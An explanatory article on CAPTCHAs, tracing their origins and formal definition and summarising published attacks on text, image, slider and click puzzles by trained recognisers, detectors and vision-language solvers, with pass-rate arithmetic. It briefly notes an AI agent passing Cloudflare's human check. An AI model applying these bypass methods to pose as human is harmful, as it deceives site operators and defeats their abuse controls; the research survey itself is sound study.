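# Automated solving of visual CAPTCHAs and the future of human-verification tests

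## What a CAPTCHA is and what makes one work

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website uses to tell human visitors from programs. The visitor might type a few warped letters, pick the buses out of a grid of nine photographs or drag a jigsaw piece into its gap. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge questioned a person and a machine and tried to pick out the machine. A CAPTCHA replaces the human judge with a computer, which sets the puzzle and marks the answer. Most CAPTCHAs have tested sight, because for a long time people read and recognised things far better than software did.

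Websites use CAPTCHAs to protect actions that are harmless once but very harmful in bulk, such as opening an email account. A program that opens thousands of accounts a minute probably belongs to a spammer. Course notes from Rutgers University list ticket scalping, comment spam and web scraping among the other targets. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes a November 1999 poll in which the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT beat Carnegie Mellon by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Slashdot had recorded voters' internet addresses to prevent repeat voting, but this evidently did not stop the programs. Bots have since come to account for most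 web traffic. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they made 57.4% of requests for web pages in one week of mid-2026 across the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites.

### Where the idea came from

Several people had the idea at about the same time. In *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished 1997 manuscript, Naor proposed that a web service should first pose a problem that people find easy and that the best known programs fail "on a non-negligible fraction of the instances". This requirement is modest, because programs may sometimes pass as long as they fail often enough to matter.

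The same year, the search engine AltaVista began using such a test. Anyone could submit a page to its index, and a page ranked higher if many others linked to it, so spammers were building thousands of pages that linked to their own and submitting them by program. Andrei Broder's group at Digital Equipment made submitters pass a character-recognition test first. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002) reports that spurious entries immediately fell by 95%. The group's patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001), describes a server that picks random characters and varies their fonts, sizes, spacing and rotation. It may also lay them over a randomly generated maze, and it ends the connection if the right answer does not arrive in time.

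Eran Reshef, Gili Raanan and Eilon Solan, who worked at the security firm Sanctum, have a patent application that also dates to 1997. In *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, they claim a "human ability challenge" with distorted content. Besides letters, they propose using objects in noisy pictures, speech, animation and language comprehension.

The name CAPTCHA came later, from Carnegie Mellon. In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist at Yahoo, told the computer science faculty there about programs that posed as people in Yahoo's chat rooms and spammers who opened hundreds of free accounts. The cryptographer Manuel Blum and his doctoral student Luis von Ahn led the group that worked on the problem, unaware of AltaVista's test. Their puzzle, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words from an 850-word dictionary, and users had to identify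 any three. Yahoo adopted a one-word version because Manber feared that the full puzzle would drive away people who wanted an account.

### The 2003 definition

Von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford then tried to apply a method from cryptography to these tests. Cryptographers assume that factoring large numbers is hard, though nobody has proved it, and prove that anyone who breaks a cipher based on it could factor such numbers. A CAPTCHA uses an unsolved AI problem in place of factoring. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that nobody can prove outright that a CAPTCHA is secure, because the human brain is already a program that passes it.

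Under their definition, a test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of the human population passes it with probability greater than β. This can be established only by measurement, and the result depends on who takes the test. Colour-blind people, for instance, may do badly on a puzzle that requires distinguishing colours.

An AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answers, and some fraction of people must be able to answer well. A program (δ, τ)-solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than time τ. The problem is considered hard if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a human-executable test for which any solver (a program that tries to pass CAPTCHAs automatically)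 with a success rate above η can serve as a component of a program that (δ, τ)-solves some hard AI problem. For a (0.95, 0.9, 0.01)-CAPTCHA, at least 95% of people pass more than 90% of the time, and any solver that passes more than 1% of the time can be used to build a program that solves a hard AI problem.

How a CAPTCHA solver can be used to solve the underlying AI problem depends on the test. If the task is to name the animal in a distorted picture, the solver already solves the AI problem. Solving the AI problem with a solver for MATCHA, another design in the 2003 paper, takes more work. In MATCHA, the task is to say whether the second of two pictures is a distorted copy of the first, while the underlying AI problem is to recover the original from the distorted copy. The method in the proof is to run the solver on the copy paired with every original in the database, then choose at random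 among the pairs it accepts as matches. If the solver's success rate is η and the database holds N pictures, this finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). The guarantee is weak unless the solver is nearly perfect. With 1,000 pictures, it is about 5% for a solver that succeeds 99% of the time and about a third for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The "public" in the name is a security requirement. Von Ahn and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, including its code and picture database, and lacks only the random numbers behind each challenge. They therefore exclude a test that asks whether paragraphs from a secret book make sense. Such a test might separate people from programs quite well, but anyone who obtained the book could pass it without any advance in AI. Google's reCAPTCHA, the best-known commercial system, also falls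 outside the definition because its code is closed.

### Who wins when a test breaks

Von Ahn and colleagues say this definition creates a win-win situation, because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. "We want people to break our Captchas," von Ahn told Robinson in 2002. The second outcome is roughly what happened with Yahoo's one-word puzzle. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, wrote a program that passed it about 80% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues welcomed this as progress in reading text generally.

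The two wins go to different parties, though. Computer vision gained from Mori and Malik's program, while Yahoo was left with a sign-up page that software could get through four times in five. According to the 2003 paper, a CAPTCHA has to hold only while the visitor is answering, so a new solver cannot undo past checks the way a new codebreaking method can expose old secrets, and the site can switch to a different hard problem. But Blum told Robinson that he did not believe people could do anything "of an intellectual nature" that computers could not, which implies that the supply of replacement problems is finite.

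Some ways of beating a CAPTCHA bring no progress in AI. Malik thought that writing a dedicated program against each of the Carnegie Mellon puzzles was feasible but a waste of time, because a small change to the puzzle would defeat the program. Spammers can also hire people to solve the tests. Account abuse at Yahoo kept rising after the company introduced its test, and Manber told Robinson that at least some of the companies responsible seemed to be using people who spent hours a day opening accounts. In such cases the test admitted humans, as it is defined to do, but this helped neither Yahoo nor AI research.

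### One verification from start to finish

The puzzle is now a small part of a CAPTCHA system, and sometimes there is no puzzle. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a site that sells concert tickets.

As the page loads, the visitor's browser fetches a script from the CAPTCHA provider. The script sends the provider a public key that identifies the ticket site, and the provider may send back a puzzle. The browser returns the visitor's answer, if there was a puzzle, along with data on mouse movements, timing and the device. The provider uses these to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely the visitor is to be a bot, and sends the browser a token, a short-lived proof that the visitor passed.

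The browser submits the token with the order form. The ticket site's server then sends the token to the provider, along with a secret key that only the site and the provider hold, and the provider replies whether the token is valid. The site then decides whether to sell the ticket, refuse, or ask for more proof. In reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle, the reply includes a score from 0.0 to 1.0. A high score indicates that the user is probably a person, and most sites use 0.5 as the threshold, according to Rijo.

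According to Google's developer guide, *Verifying the user's response*, a reCAPTCHA token lasts two minutes and a site can check it only once. Tokens for Turnstile, Cloudflare's competing product, last five minutes and are also meant for a single use, according to Cloudflare's *Validate the token*. These limits prevent an attacker from reusing one token many times, but they do not establish who obtained it. Existing systems do not tie the token to the browser that requested it, as Paul and colleagues stress, so a worker at a solving service (a business that passes CAPTCHAs for customers) can obtain the token in one country and a bot can use it in another.

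### Pass rates, retries and cost

Accuracy is the share of individual letters or pictures that a solver gets right. The pass rate is the share of whole challenges it gets right, and the two can differ greatly. If a solver judges each picture in a nine-picture grid correctly with probability 0.95, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole grid right with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

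But the solver can try again. At a pass rate of 63%, three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.37³, about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. A solver with pass rate p needs on average 1/p attempts per pass, so the cost per pass is the cost per attempt divided by p. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a pass costs about 0.16 cents at a pass rate of 63% and one cent at 10%. A program that fails nine times in ten can still be profitable unless the site blocks it after repeated failures.

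| Accuracy per picture | Pass rate on nine pictures | At least one pass in three tries | Average attempts per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13% | 35% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 39% | 77% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 63% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 91% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |

The table assumes that a solver's errors are independent, which is often false. A solver that cannot recognise a distant bicycle will fail on bicycles every time, so retries help less than the table suggests. The pass rate also depends on grading. If the provider allows one wrong picture in nine, a solver that is 95% accurate on each picture passes about 93% of the time instead of 63%.

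Defenders can also combine several challenges. Von Ahn and colleagues note that if the best program passes 10% of challenges, it passes two in a row only 1% of the time, but a person who passes 90% of single challenges passes only 81% of pairs. Their remedy is to set m challenges and admit anyone who passes more than k of them. They show that if human success β exceeds machine success η by any amount, some choice of m and k separates the two almost perfectly. The test therefore depends on the human–machine gap, the difference between people and solvers on the same test, which can be measured in pass rate, time or cost. The bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(β − η)², so it rises 64-fold when the gap in pass rate shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10. People won't complete that many challenges to buy a concert ticket, and repetition stops helping once solvers pass as often as people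 do.

### The least able visitor and the best affordable solver

A website has to admit the least able legitimate visitor and stop the best affordable solver, so even a wide gap between the average person and the average program may be of little use. A test can meet the 2003 definition with α at 0.95 and still shut out one person in twenty. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that a test of sight excludes people who cannot see, so they named a CAPTCHA based on understanding text as an important goal. Extra distortion does not solve the problem, since it may hinder a visitor with poor eyesight more than it hinders the solver.

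Whether an attacker can afford to solve a CAPTCHA depends on what a pass is worth. Rijo describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic: the task should be easy for a person and expensive to automate. The same puzzle may therefore keep spam out of a comment form, where each pass earns the spammer a fraction of a cent, but fail to protect a ticket sale, where a resold seat can bring in a hundred dollars. Attackers can also pay people to solve any puzzle that people can do, which limits how much a pass can cost.

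Attackers have had a growing choice of software below that ceiling. A detector is a small neural network trained to find or name objects from a fixed list, such as buses and traffic lights, in pictures. It is fast and cheap to run but cannot recognise anything outside its list. Other trained recognisers broke distorted-text CAPTCHAs first, and detectors later broke the picture grids.

A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. It can process the instruction along with the picture, so it doesn't need training on each new puzzle, but it uses far more computation per answer than a detector.

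An agent is a model that operates a browser or computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Agents encounter CAPTCHAs during ordinary tasks. According to the Rutgers University notes, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent passed Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" check in 2025 by moving the cursor, clicking and waiting, without having to solve a puzzle.

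## How trained recognisers broke text and picture tests

Between 2003 and 2024, researchers beat most of the visual CAPTCHAs in wide use, first distorted words and later photographs. They mostly used recognisers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to name what a picture shows. General-purpose models have since taken over much of this work, but the earlier attacks help explain why websites gave up distorted text. Those attacks also produced pass rates that people still quote, sometimes without noticing what the rates measure.

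### Separating letters and naming them

A program that reads distorted text must separate the letters, by finding their positions and order, and identify each one. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), which uses another name for CAPTCHAs, sorts the usual distortions by which of these tasks they make harder. Scattered positions, textured backgrounds and stray lines or arcs make letters hard to separate, while rotation, resizing and warping make them hard to identify even once separated.

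Machines found it easier to name letters than to separate them. A neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit labelled examples, can learn to tell a bent R from a bent K using only a modest number of cut-out letters. Chellapilla and colleagues found that networks did much better than people at recognising letters that were already separate, so extra warping was likely to hinder human visitors more than automated solvers.

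Separating the letters is harder because the program isn't given their positions. It has to try many positions, most of which hold half a letter, the join between two letters or clutter. As Chellapilla and Simard pointed out in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), there are too many kinds of non-letter to cover in training, so a network trained on letters keeps mistaking other shapes for letters. The program then has to work out which candidates are real, and there are 125,970 ways to choose eight letters from 20 candidates. People are surprisingly good at separating letters, so designers came to rely on crowded letters and clutter.

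The best-known early break simplified the task by using a dictionary. In 2003 Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, attacked EZ-Gimpy, a one-word puzzle used by Yahoo that drew its answers from a list of 561 English words. Their first method sampled a few dozen points in the picture and compared the pattern of edges around each point with stored patterns for the 26 letters. This produced guesses about which letters were where, and the program linked guesses that could be neighbours in a word. Most chains of links spelled nonsense, so the program kept a dictionary word only if every three-letter sequence in it appeared somewhere among the chains. A slower, more exact comparison then chose between the few remaining words. This method solved 158 of 191 puzzles (83%). A second method, which matched whole words instead of letters, solved 176 (92%).

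Mori and Malik also tested their program on the full Gimpy puzzle, where pairs of words overlap and single letters are often illegible, even to a person. The program used the first two or last two letters of each word to draw up a shortlist, then compared whole words. In a trial of 24 puzzles, it found at least one correct word in 92%, at least two in 75% and the required three in 33%. The 33% is a rough figure because the trial was so small.

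The 561-word dictionary was itself a serious weakness, because a random guess from it would pass once in 561 tries. Yahoo dropped it in August 2004 and switched to random strings of letters and digits.

Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft, broke six tests without using a dictionary. For each test they labelled 2,500 puzzles by hand and trained a neural network of the same design to name letters. They also wrote rules for separating the letters in each test, which mostly cleaned up the picture and looked for connected blobs of about the right size. The program passes a puzzle only if it separates the letters correctly and names every one, so the pass rate is the separation rate multiplied by the naming rate raised to the power of the number of letters. For the email service Mailblocks, which used seven letters, this gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%.

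| Test | Puzzles with letters correctly separated | Single letters correctly named | Average length | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, from August 2004 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, before August 2004 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

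The network recognised single letters about equally well on Register.com's test and Google's, but the program passed Register.com's nearly ten times as often because Google's letters often touched and the simple rules could not separate them. Yahoo's replacement test was easier to break than the one it replaced. It no longer used dictionary words, but this did not hinder attackers who weren't using a dictionary, and its new black-and-white design made the letters easier to recognise.

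Chellapilla and Simard thought that a program should pass no more than once in 10,000 tries, because an automatic attempt costs so little compared with hiring a person. Even the two strongest tests let programs pass almost 500 times as often as that.

In response, they made the letters even harder to separate by adding arcs that look like pieces of letters, which give a solver more false candidates. Microsoft used a similar design for Hotmail registrations. The defender could also easily change the fonts or the arcs, and the attacker would then have to write new rules for separating the letters. By 2008, attackers had published ways to do this for Microsoft's and Yahoo's tests.

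### Solvers that did both jobs at once

Hand-written rules limited solvers for about ten years. According to *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014), many prominent sites pushed letters together until they touched, and no general method existed for separating them. Earlier programs had cut the picture up first and then identified the pieces. Bursztein and colleagues' program considered possible cuts together with the characters each cut would produce. A cut that yields a clear G and a clear 7 is more likely to be right than one that yields two shapeless fragments.

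The same program, with no adjustment between tests, passed 51.09% of CNN's puzzles, 38.68% of those from the Chinese search engine Baidu, 33.34% of reCAPTCHA's and 5.33% of Yahoo's. Even the Yahoo rate, about one pass in 19 tries, is over 500 times the limit that Chellapilla and Simard had proposed. In 2016 *A simple generic attack on text captchas* reported pass rates of 5% to 77% on a wide range of tests, including those of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Amazon. That attack took less than 15 seconds per puzzle on average on a standard desktop computer.

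Google researchers Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a single network to read house numbers in street photographs, as described in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network produced the whole number from raw pixels, with no separate stage for finding or cutting out the digits. It got more than 96% of complete numbers right on a public collection of house numbers, and was right 99.8% of the time on the hardest category of Google's own reCAPTCHA text.

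Few attackers could have matched this in 2013. Google had tens of millions of labelled street numbers and the computers to train very large networks. But the result mattered to Google because it owned reCAPTCHA. If a program can read 99.8% of the hardest puzzles, more distortion will mostly keep out people rather than programs. Google released reCAPTCHA v2, with picture puzzles, in 2014 and shut down the old text version in March 2018 (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, 2021).

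The AI company Vicarious focused more on reducing the training a solver needed. Its co-founder Dileep George complained that earlier attacks had exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, so a slight change to the test would stop them, according to Ideastream's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017). Vicarious used one model of letter shapes to find letters, separate them, identify them and work out which one lay in front of another.

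In its own account of the work, published in *Science* in 2017, Vicarious reports accuracy rates of 66.6% on reCAPTCHA text, 64.4% on the commercial product BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo's test and 57.1% on PayPal's. A version tuned to one style of text reached up to 90%. Vicarious considered a test ineffective if a program passed it more than 1% of the time. That standard is 100 times looser than Microsoft's, and text CAPTCHAs failed both.

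### Cats, dogs and compounding errors

In *Asirra* (2007), Elson, Douceur and colleagues proposed a test that shows visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asks them to pick out the cats. The photographs came from a collection of three million held by Petfinder, a pet adoption site. In user studies, people passed the test 99.6% of the time and took less than half a minute. Elson and colleagues estimated that a program would have at best a one in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision improved dramatically.

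That estimate is lower than the one in 4,096 chance of passing by tossing a coin for each picture, so it presumably includes the effect of extra safeguards. The designers also gave a simpler estimate of 0.2% for an attack by machine vision, which corresponds to a program that is right about 60% of the time on each picture, since 0.6¹² is about 0.002.

In 2008 Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, trained a program on the colours and textures of Asirra's pictures of cats and dogs. It classified 82.7% of pictures correctly, which was enough to pass 10.3% of whole challenges. In 2012 Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, in *Cats and Dogs*, reached 92.9% per picture with a program that looked for the shape of the animal's face, and estimated that it had a 42% chance of passing a challenge in a single try. They had trained it on a separate collection of pet photographs, so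 an attacker didn't need pictures from the test.

Asirra relied on a solver's errors compounding over twelve pictures, which works much better against a weak recogniser than a good one. Accuracy per picture rose by roughly half, from about 60% in the designers' estimate to 92.9% in 2012, but the pass rate rose about 200-fold. At 99% accuracy per picture, the pass rate would be 89%, and the test would need about 230 pictures to bring it down to 10%. People could probably still sort that many correctly, judging by how rarely they failed on twelve, but no one would do it to post a comment.

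Golle also tested two safeguards that Asirra's designers had suggested. One gave partial credit for near misses, to spare people who got a single picture wrong. Golle found that it weakened the test considerably. A program with 82.7% accuracy per picture gets all twelve right about one time in ten, but at least eleven right more than a third of the time. The other safeguard, which limited how many attempts a visitor could make, worked better. Golle thought that Asirra could still offer a reasonable balance of convenience and security with this limit in place.

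### From single tiles to boxes on a grid

Google's picture puzzles used many more kinds of object than Asirra's two. The simplest attack uses a classifier, which takes one picture and scores each name on a fixed list. The solver runs the classifier on each tile separately and selects the tiles where the requested object scores high enough. Errors compound across tiles, as they did with Asirra.

*I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) describes an attack on an early version of reCAPTCHA's picture test, which showed a sample picture, usually with a hint such as "wine", and nine candidates. The attack program sent the pictures to an image-tagging service, which returned a list of words for each one. It selected candidates whose tags matched the hint and discarded those whose tags matched something else. To choose the rest of its selections, it used a small trained model that scored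 how closely a set of tags fitted the hint. The program passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges and took about 19 seconds on each.

Part of this success came from weaknesses in the test. Most challenges had two correct pictures, and reCAPTCHA accepted an answer that also included one wrong picture, so the program always selected three. In a simulation on 700 stored challenges, the best tagging service passed up to 61.2% under this lenient marking but chose exactly the right pictures in only 40.2%. Google also reused its pictures, and one sample picture appeared in 92 different challenges. Sivakorn and colleagues had labelled 3,000 pictures by hand before the live run, and their program found 1,515 of the run's sample pictures in that collection. It therefore did not need to recognise the sample in roughly two-thirds of the challenges.

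The same approach passed 83.5% of 200 challenges from Facebook, which showed twelve pictures instead of nine. Facebook's test was easier despite the extra pictures, because they were sharper and the wrong answers had nothing in common with the right ones. Google tended to surround a picture of food with pictures of other food, and the tags were often too vague to distinguish the dishes.

Google's reCAPTCHA still served its hardest text puzzles when a user solved challenges repeatedly or a browser failed its checks. Programs could already solve these puzzles, so Sivakorn and colleagues suspected that Google was using them against paid human solvers.

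Google changed the picture test after Sivakorn and colleagues disclosed their attack. By 2019, when Hossen and colleagues collected 10,385 challenges from eight websites, the test used ordinary street scenes with several objects in each. reCAPTCHA often cut one photograph into a grid, so a bus might fill three cells and leave a bit of bumper in a fourth. This made the test harder for programs that looked at one cell at a time. A cell with a crosswalk might also contain a car and a traffic light, and a commercial tagging service would name only the car and the light. Four such services passed between 19% and 47% of 100 live challenges each. Hossen and colleagues then trained their own classifier on more than 98,000 pictures, and it passed 21%.

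Solvers got much further with a detector, which processes the whole photograph. For each object it finds, a detector returns a name, a confidence score and the coordinates of a rectangular box around the object. The solver lays the puzzle's grid over the photograph, discards boxes with the wrong name and selects every cell that a remaining box reaches into. It can therefore find a bus that spans four cells as a single object, without having to identify the fragment in each cell. Some selections are wrong because objects aren't rectangular. The box around a motorcycle may have empty corners, so the solver may select a cell that contains only road.

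Hossen and colleagues submitted 800 challenges to four websites. In 12 cases a click on the checkbox was enough, and the detector-based solver passed 656 of the other 788, or 83.25%, in about 20 seconds on average. Its detectors scored only 57.4% and 51.8% on mean average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and wrongly reported ones. The solver can miss a car and still pass, because it only needs boxes that cover the right cells, and two cars parked together may well occupy the same ones.

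Website owners could do little about this. reCAPTCHA lets them choose between three security levels, and Hossen and colleagues tested the solver on 50 challenges at each. It passed 82% at the easiest setting for users and 84% at the most secure one.

### How a solver with 82% accuracy passed every session

The published pass rate reached 100% in 2024, when Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their solver had passed all 100 of its runs on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page. They concluded that "we are now officially in the age beyond captchas".

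Their classifier was much less accurate than this suggests. They had trained it on about 14,000 labelled pictures to choose among 13 kinds of object, and its first choice was right 82.4% of the time. It recognised every hydrant and 97% of the buses, but only 84% of the bridges. If its errors were independent and reCAPTCHA allowed none, it would solve a grid of nine pictures 0.824⁹, or about 17.5%, of the time.

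Both figures can be true because the 100% refers to sessions. A session begins when a visitor requests access and ends when reCAPTCHA grants it or the visitor gives up. A wrong answer normally brings another puzzle. A solver that gets 17.5% of puzzles right has a 90% chance of at least one success in 12 puzzles and a 99% chance in 24. Over those 100 runs, Plesner and colleagues' program went through an average of 19 puzzles per session, with a median of 13 and a maximum of 91. If reCAPTCHA had turned visitors away after ten puzzles, at least half of these sessions would have failed.

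The solver also skipped puzzles it could not answer. For puzzles that cut one photograph into 16 cells, Plesner and colleagues used an existing network that traces the outlines of objects, but it covered only nine of the 13 kinds of object. If the target was one of the other four, such as stairs, the solver moved on to the next puzzle, and the skip did not count against the 100% success rate.

The arithmetic above gives only a rough estimate of how often the solver was right. The 82.4% figure probably understates how well the classifier performed on the puzzles, since mistaking a bridge for a chimney counts as an error but does no harm when the puzzle asks for buses. A right answer also did not always end the session, because reCAPTCHA gives more puzzles to visitors it rates as suspicious. With the same classifier, the average number of puzzles fell from 8.4 to 2.7 when the browser had a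 real person's browsing history, so much of the difficulty did not come from recognising pictures.

The solver failed in one earlier set-up. It passed about 20 sessions in a row, but then reCAPTCHA kept serving it puzzles until Plesner and colleagues stopped the experiment after about 200.

Plesner and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with the 68–71% of earlier solvers, including Sivakorn's. This overstates the advance, because Sivakorn and colleagues counted how many challenges their program passed, while Plesner and colleagues counted how many sessions ended in success, however many puzzles that took. The comparison also omits the 83.25% reported by Hossen and colleagues, whose paper Plesner and colleagues cite. Hossen's tests could also involve several puzzles, but more than 80% of the passes needed only one.

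The comparison with people is more informative because both are measured in puzzles per session. Under the same conditions, the program needed 2.7 puzzles on average and a human volunteer needed 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). There was only one volunteer, and reCAPTCHA mostly gave that person the slower type of puzzle, in which new pictures replace the ones the visitor clicks. This is too little evidence to show that the program was better than people, but there was no sign that it did much worse, as it would have to for the CAPTCHA to be useful.

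### Sliders and clicks

In a basic slider puzzle, the visitor drags a jigsaw piece into a gap, so the answer is a single number, the distance from the piece to the gap. A program can find the gap by its outline or with a trained detector, and it doesn't need to learn a list of words or objects. A click puzzle asks the visitor to click on certain objects in a picture. The program finds the objects with a detector, names them with a classifier, and clicks on the right ones. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes work by Weng and colleagues, who used neural networks against slider puzzles, click puzzles and picture selection. Their solvers passed the picture-selection tests 79% to 90% of the time.

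reCAPTCHA's own click puzzles keep replacing the pictures that a visitor clicks, until none of them shows the requested object. Hossen and colleagues' solver passed 62 of 87 of these, or 71.26%, compared with 84.74% of the ordinary selection puzzles. Each new picture is another chance to make a mistake, and reCAPTCHA was strict about mistakes here. When Hossen and colleagues deliberately submitted answers with a wrong or missing click, it accepted at most 6% of them. The click puzzles also took the solver about 44 seconds on average, against 17 for the others. People had to wait for the new pictures too, so the delay was no help in telling the two apart.

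### A fixed list of objects

All these trained classifiers and detectors could recognise only the kinds of object in their training data. A classifier trained on 13 kinds will sort a picture of a tractor into one of those 13, and it produces no score for tractors if a puzzle asks for them. *Robot Visions* (2026) notes that specialised solvers all needed training on CAPTCHA pictures, whatever type of network they used. Salman and Bicakci found boats, taxis and tractors in reCAPTCHA puzzles, and the classifier published by Plesner and colleagues could handle none of them.

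An operator could therefore set a solver back by changing the objects its puzzles asked for, and Google changed them. In 2016, most of the hints that Sivakorn and colleagues recorded were for food and drink, such as sushi, pasta and wine. By 2019, buses, traffic lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants made up over three-quarters of the challenges that Hossen and colleagues collected. The hand-labelled pictures from 2016 would have been nearly useless against these. Google also phased out shop fronts in 2019, while Hossen and colleagues were still collecting data.

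The defence was weak, though, partly because the new objects had to be things that almost every visitor would recognise at once, in photographs that Google could obtain in large numbers. This kept the list short: Hossen and colleagues found only 19 kinds of object, and the ten most common accounted for over 95% of the selection puzzles they attempted. A solver could do badly on rare objects and still pass most of the time. When Salman and Bicakci gave every kind of object equal weight, Hossen's success rate was 60.74% and Plesner's was 75.69%, well below the headline figures. An operator would have to replace most of the list to stop a solver, since it could skip a few new objects and wait for a familiar one.

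Attackers could also adapt to new objects fairly quickly. Hossen and colleagues gathered 4,800 pictures from the web and 2,100 from reCAPTCHA to cover objects missing from a standard public collection, labelled them by hand and trained a second detector in two days. Plesner and colleagues saved much of the labour by having their existing classifier propose labels for new pictures and then correcting its mistakes. Changing the objects therefore delayed a determined attacker by perhaps a few weeks, as long as each new object required more pictures to be collected and labelled. Vision-language models removed most of that work because they have no fixed list of objects.

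## Solvers built on general vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from all kinds of pictures and text about them, so in principle it can attempt even types of puzzle designed after its training ended.

Early general vision-language models failed most puzzles that needed more than recognition. Since 2024, researchers have mostly worked on aids for the model, such as programs that split up the task and written records of the scene. Some have gone back to training models on CAPTCHAs.

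### From an instruction to a click

In a hypothetical puzzle, a drawing shows a table with a lamp, two red mugs, a blue mug and a red bowl, and the visitor must click the red mug nearest the lamp.

The solver first turns the instruction into a goal, which is to click once on the red mug closer to the lamp. It then describes the picture. The lamp is on the right with the blue mug beside it, one red mug is in the middle, and the other is on the left with the bowl. Next it breaks the task into steps. It has to find the mugs, discard any that aren't red, and compare how far the rest are from the lamp. This leaves the mug in the middle. To click it, the solver has to convert "the mug in the middle" into a position on the screen. Finally it checks that the object at that position meets every condition and, after clicking, that the page has responded.

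No stage requires a training set of mugs and lamps, but a mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong. The model may miss a mug, mistake the bowl for a mug, choose the blue mug because it is nearest, or choose the right mug but click beside it.

### Simpler questions and a search for the answer

To measure where plain models go wrong, Deng, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Oedipus*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 50 puzzles of five commercial types. In one type, the solver must turn an object to face a given direction, and in another, line up five identical pieces in a row. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it identified the task correctly 90.1% of the time but solved only 21.0% of the puzzles. On average it divided a puzzle into 4.4 steps and got 2.4 of them right.

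When a step had a single condition, such as finding all the cylinders, the models found the right objects 80.8% of the time, but with two or more conditions, as in "the red cylinder", they did so only 25.0% of the time. If errors are independent, two single-condition searches in a row would both succeed about 65% of the time (0.808²), so splitting the search should help even though it adds a step.

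Deng and colleagues' solver, Oedipus, enforces this split. A language model writes a plan in a small formal language that allows only one condition per search. An ordinary program checks the plan and returns it for correction if it breaks the rules. A vision-language model then carries out the corrected plan on the picture. The corrections raised the share of correct plans from 59.8% to 93.7% and the average pass rate on four puzzle types from 39.5% to 63.5%. On the five-in-a-row puzzle, GPT-4 passed 2.6% of the time without the split and 80.2% with it.

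The success rate on the rotation puzzle stayed at 37.4%. The model could not identify precisely enough which way an object faced, and Oedipus had no simpler question to substitute. Oedipus was also slow, averaging 146.5 seconds per puzzle overall and over six minutes for rotation. It did not check its intermediate answers, because Deng and colleagues considered the extra model calls too expensive.

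*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Halligan, a solver intended to handle a wider range of puzzles. Halligan treats every puzzle as a search for the best-scoring answer. It derives the possible answers from the picture and its controls, and the way to score them from the instruction. For a slider, the possible answers are positions along the track, and the score is how well the piece fits the gap. For the mug puzzle, they would be the objects on the table, scored by how well each matches the description. The model writes a short program to run the search. This program uses separate vision models to find objects and OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare candidates.

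A vision-language model on its own has to infer how each puzzle works from scratch. Halligan represents sliders, grids and rotating objects the same way, as frames that contain parts and points, so it can use one method to solve them all.

Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges from 26 types of CAPTCHA, or 60.7%, without examples or extra training. Once it had described a puzzle, it took a median of 4.5 seconds to compose an answer and 6.3 seconds to carry it out. Teoh and colleagues also sorted its 1,023 failures by cause:

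| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong choice when comparing candidate answers | 47.7% |
| Near miss, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one | 27.4% |
| Bad output from the separate vision models | 21.3% |
| Misread instruction | 3.6% |

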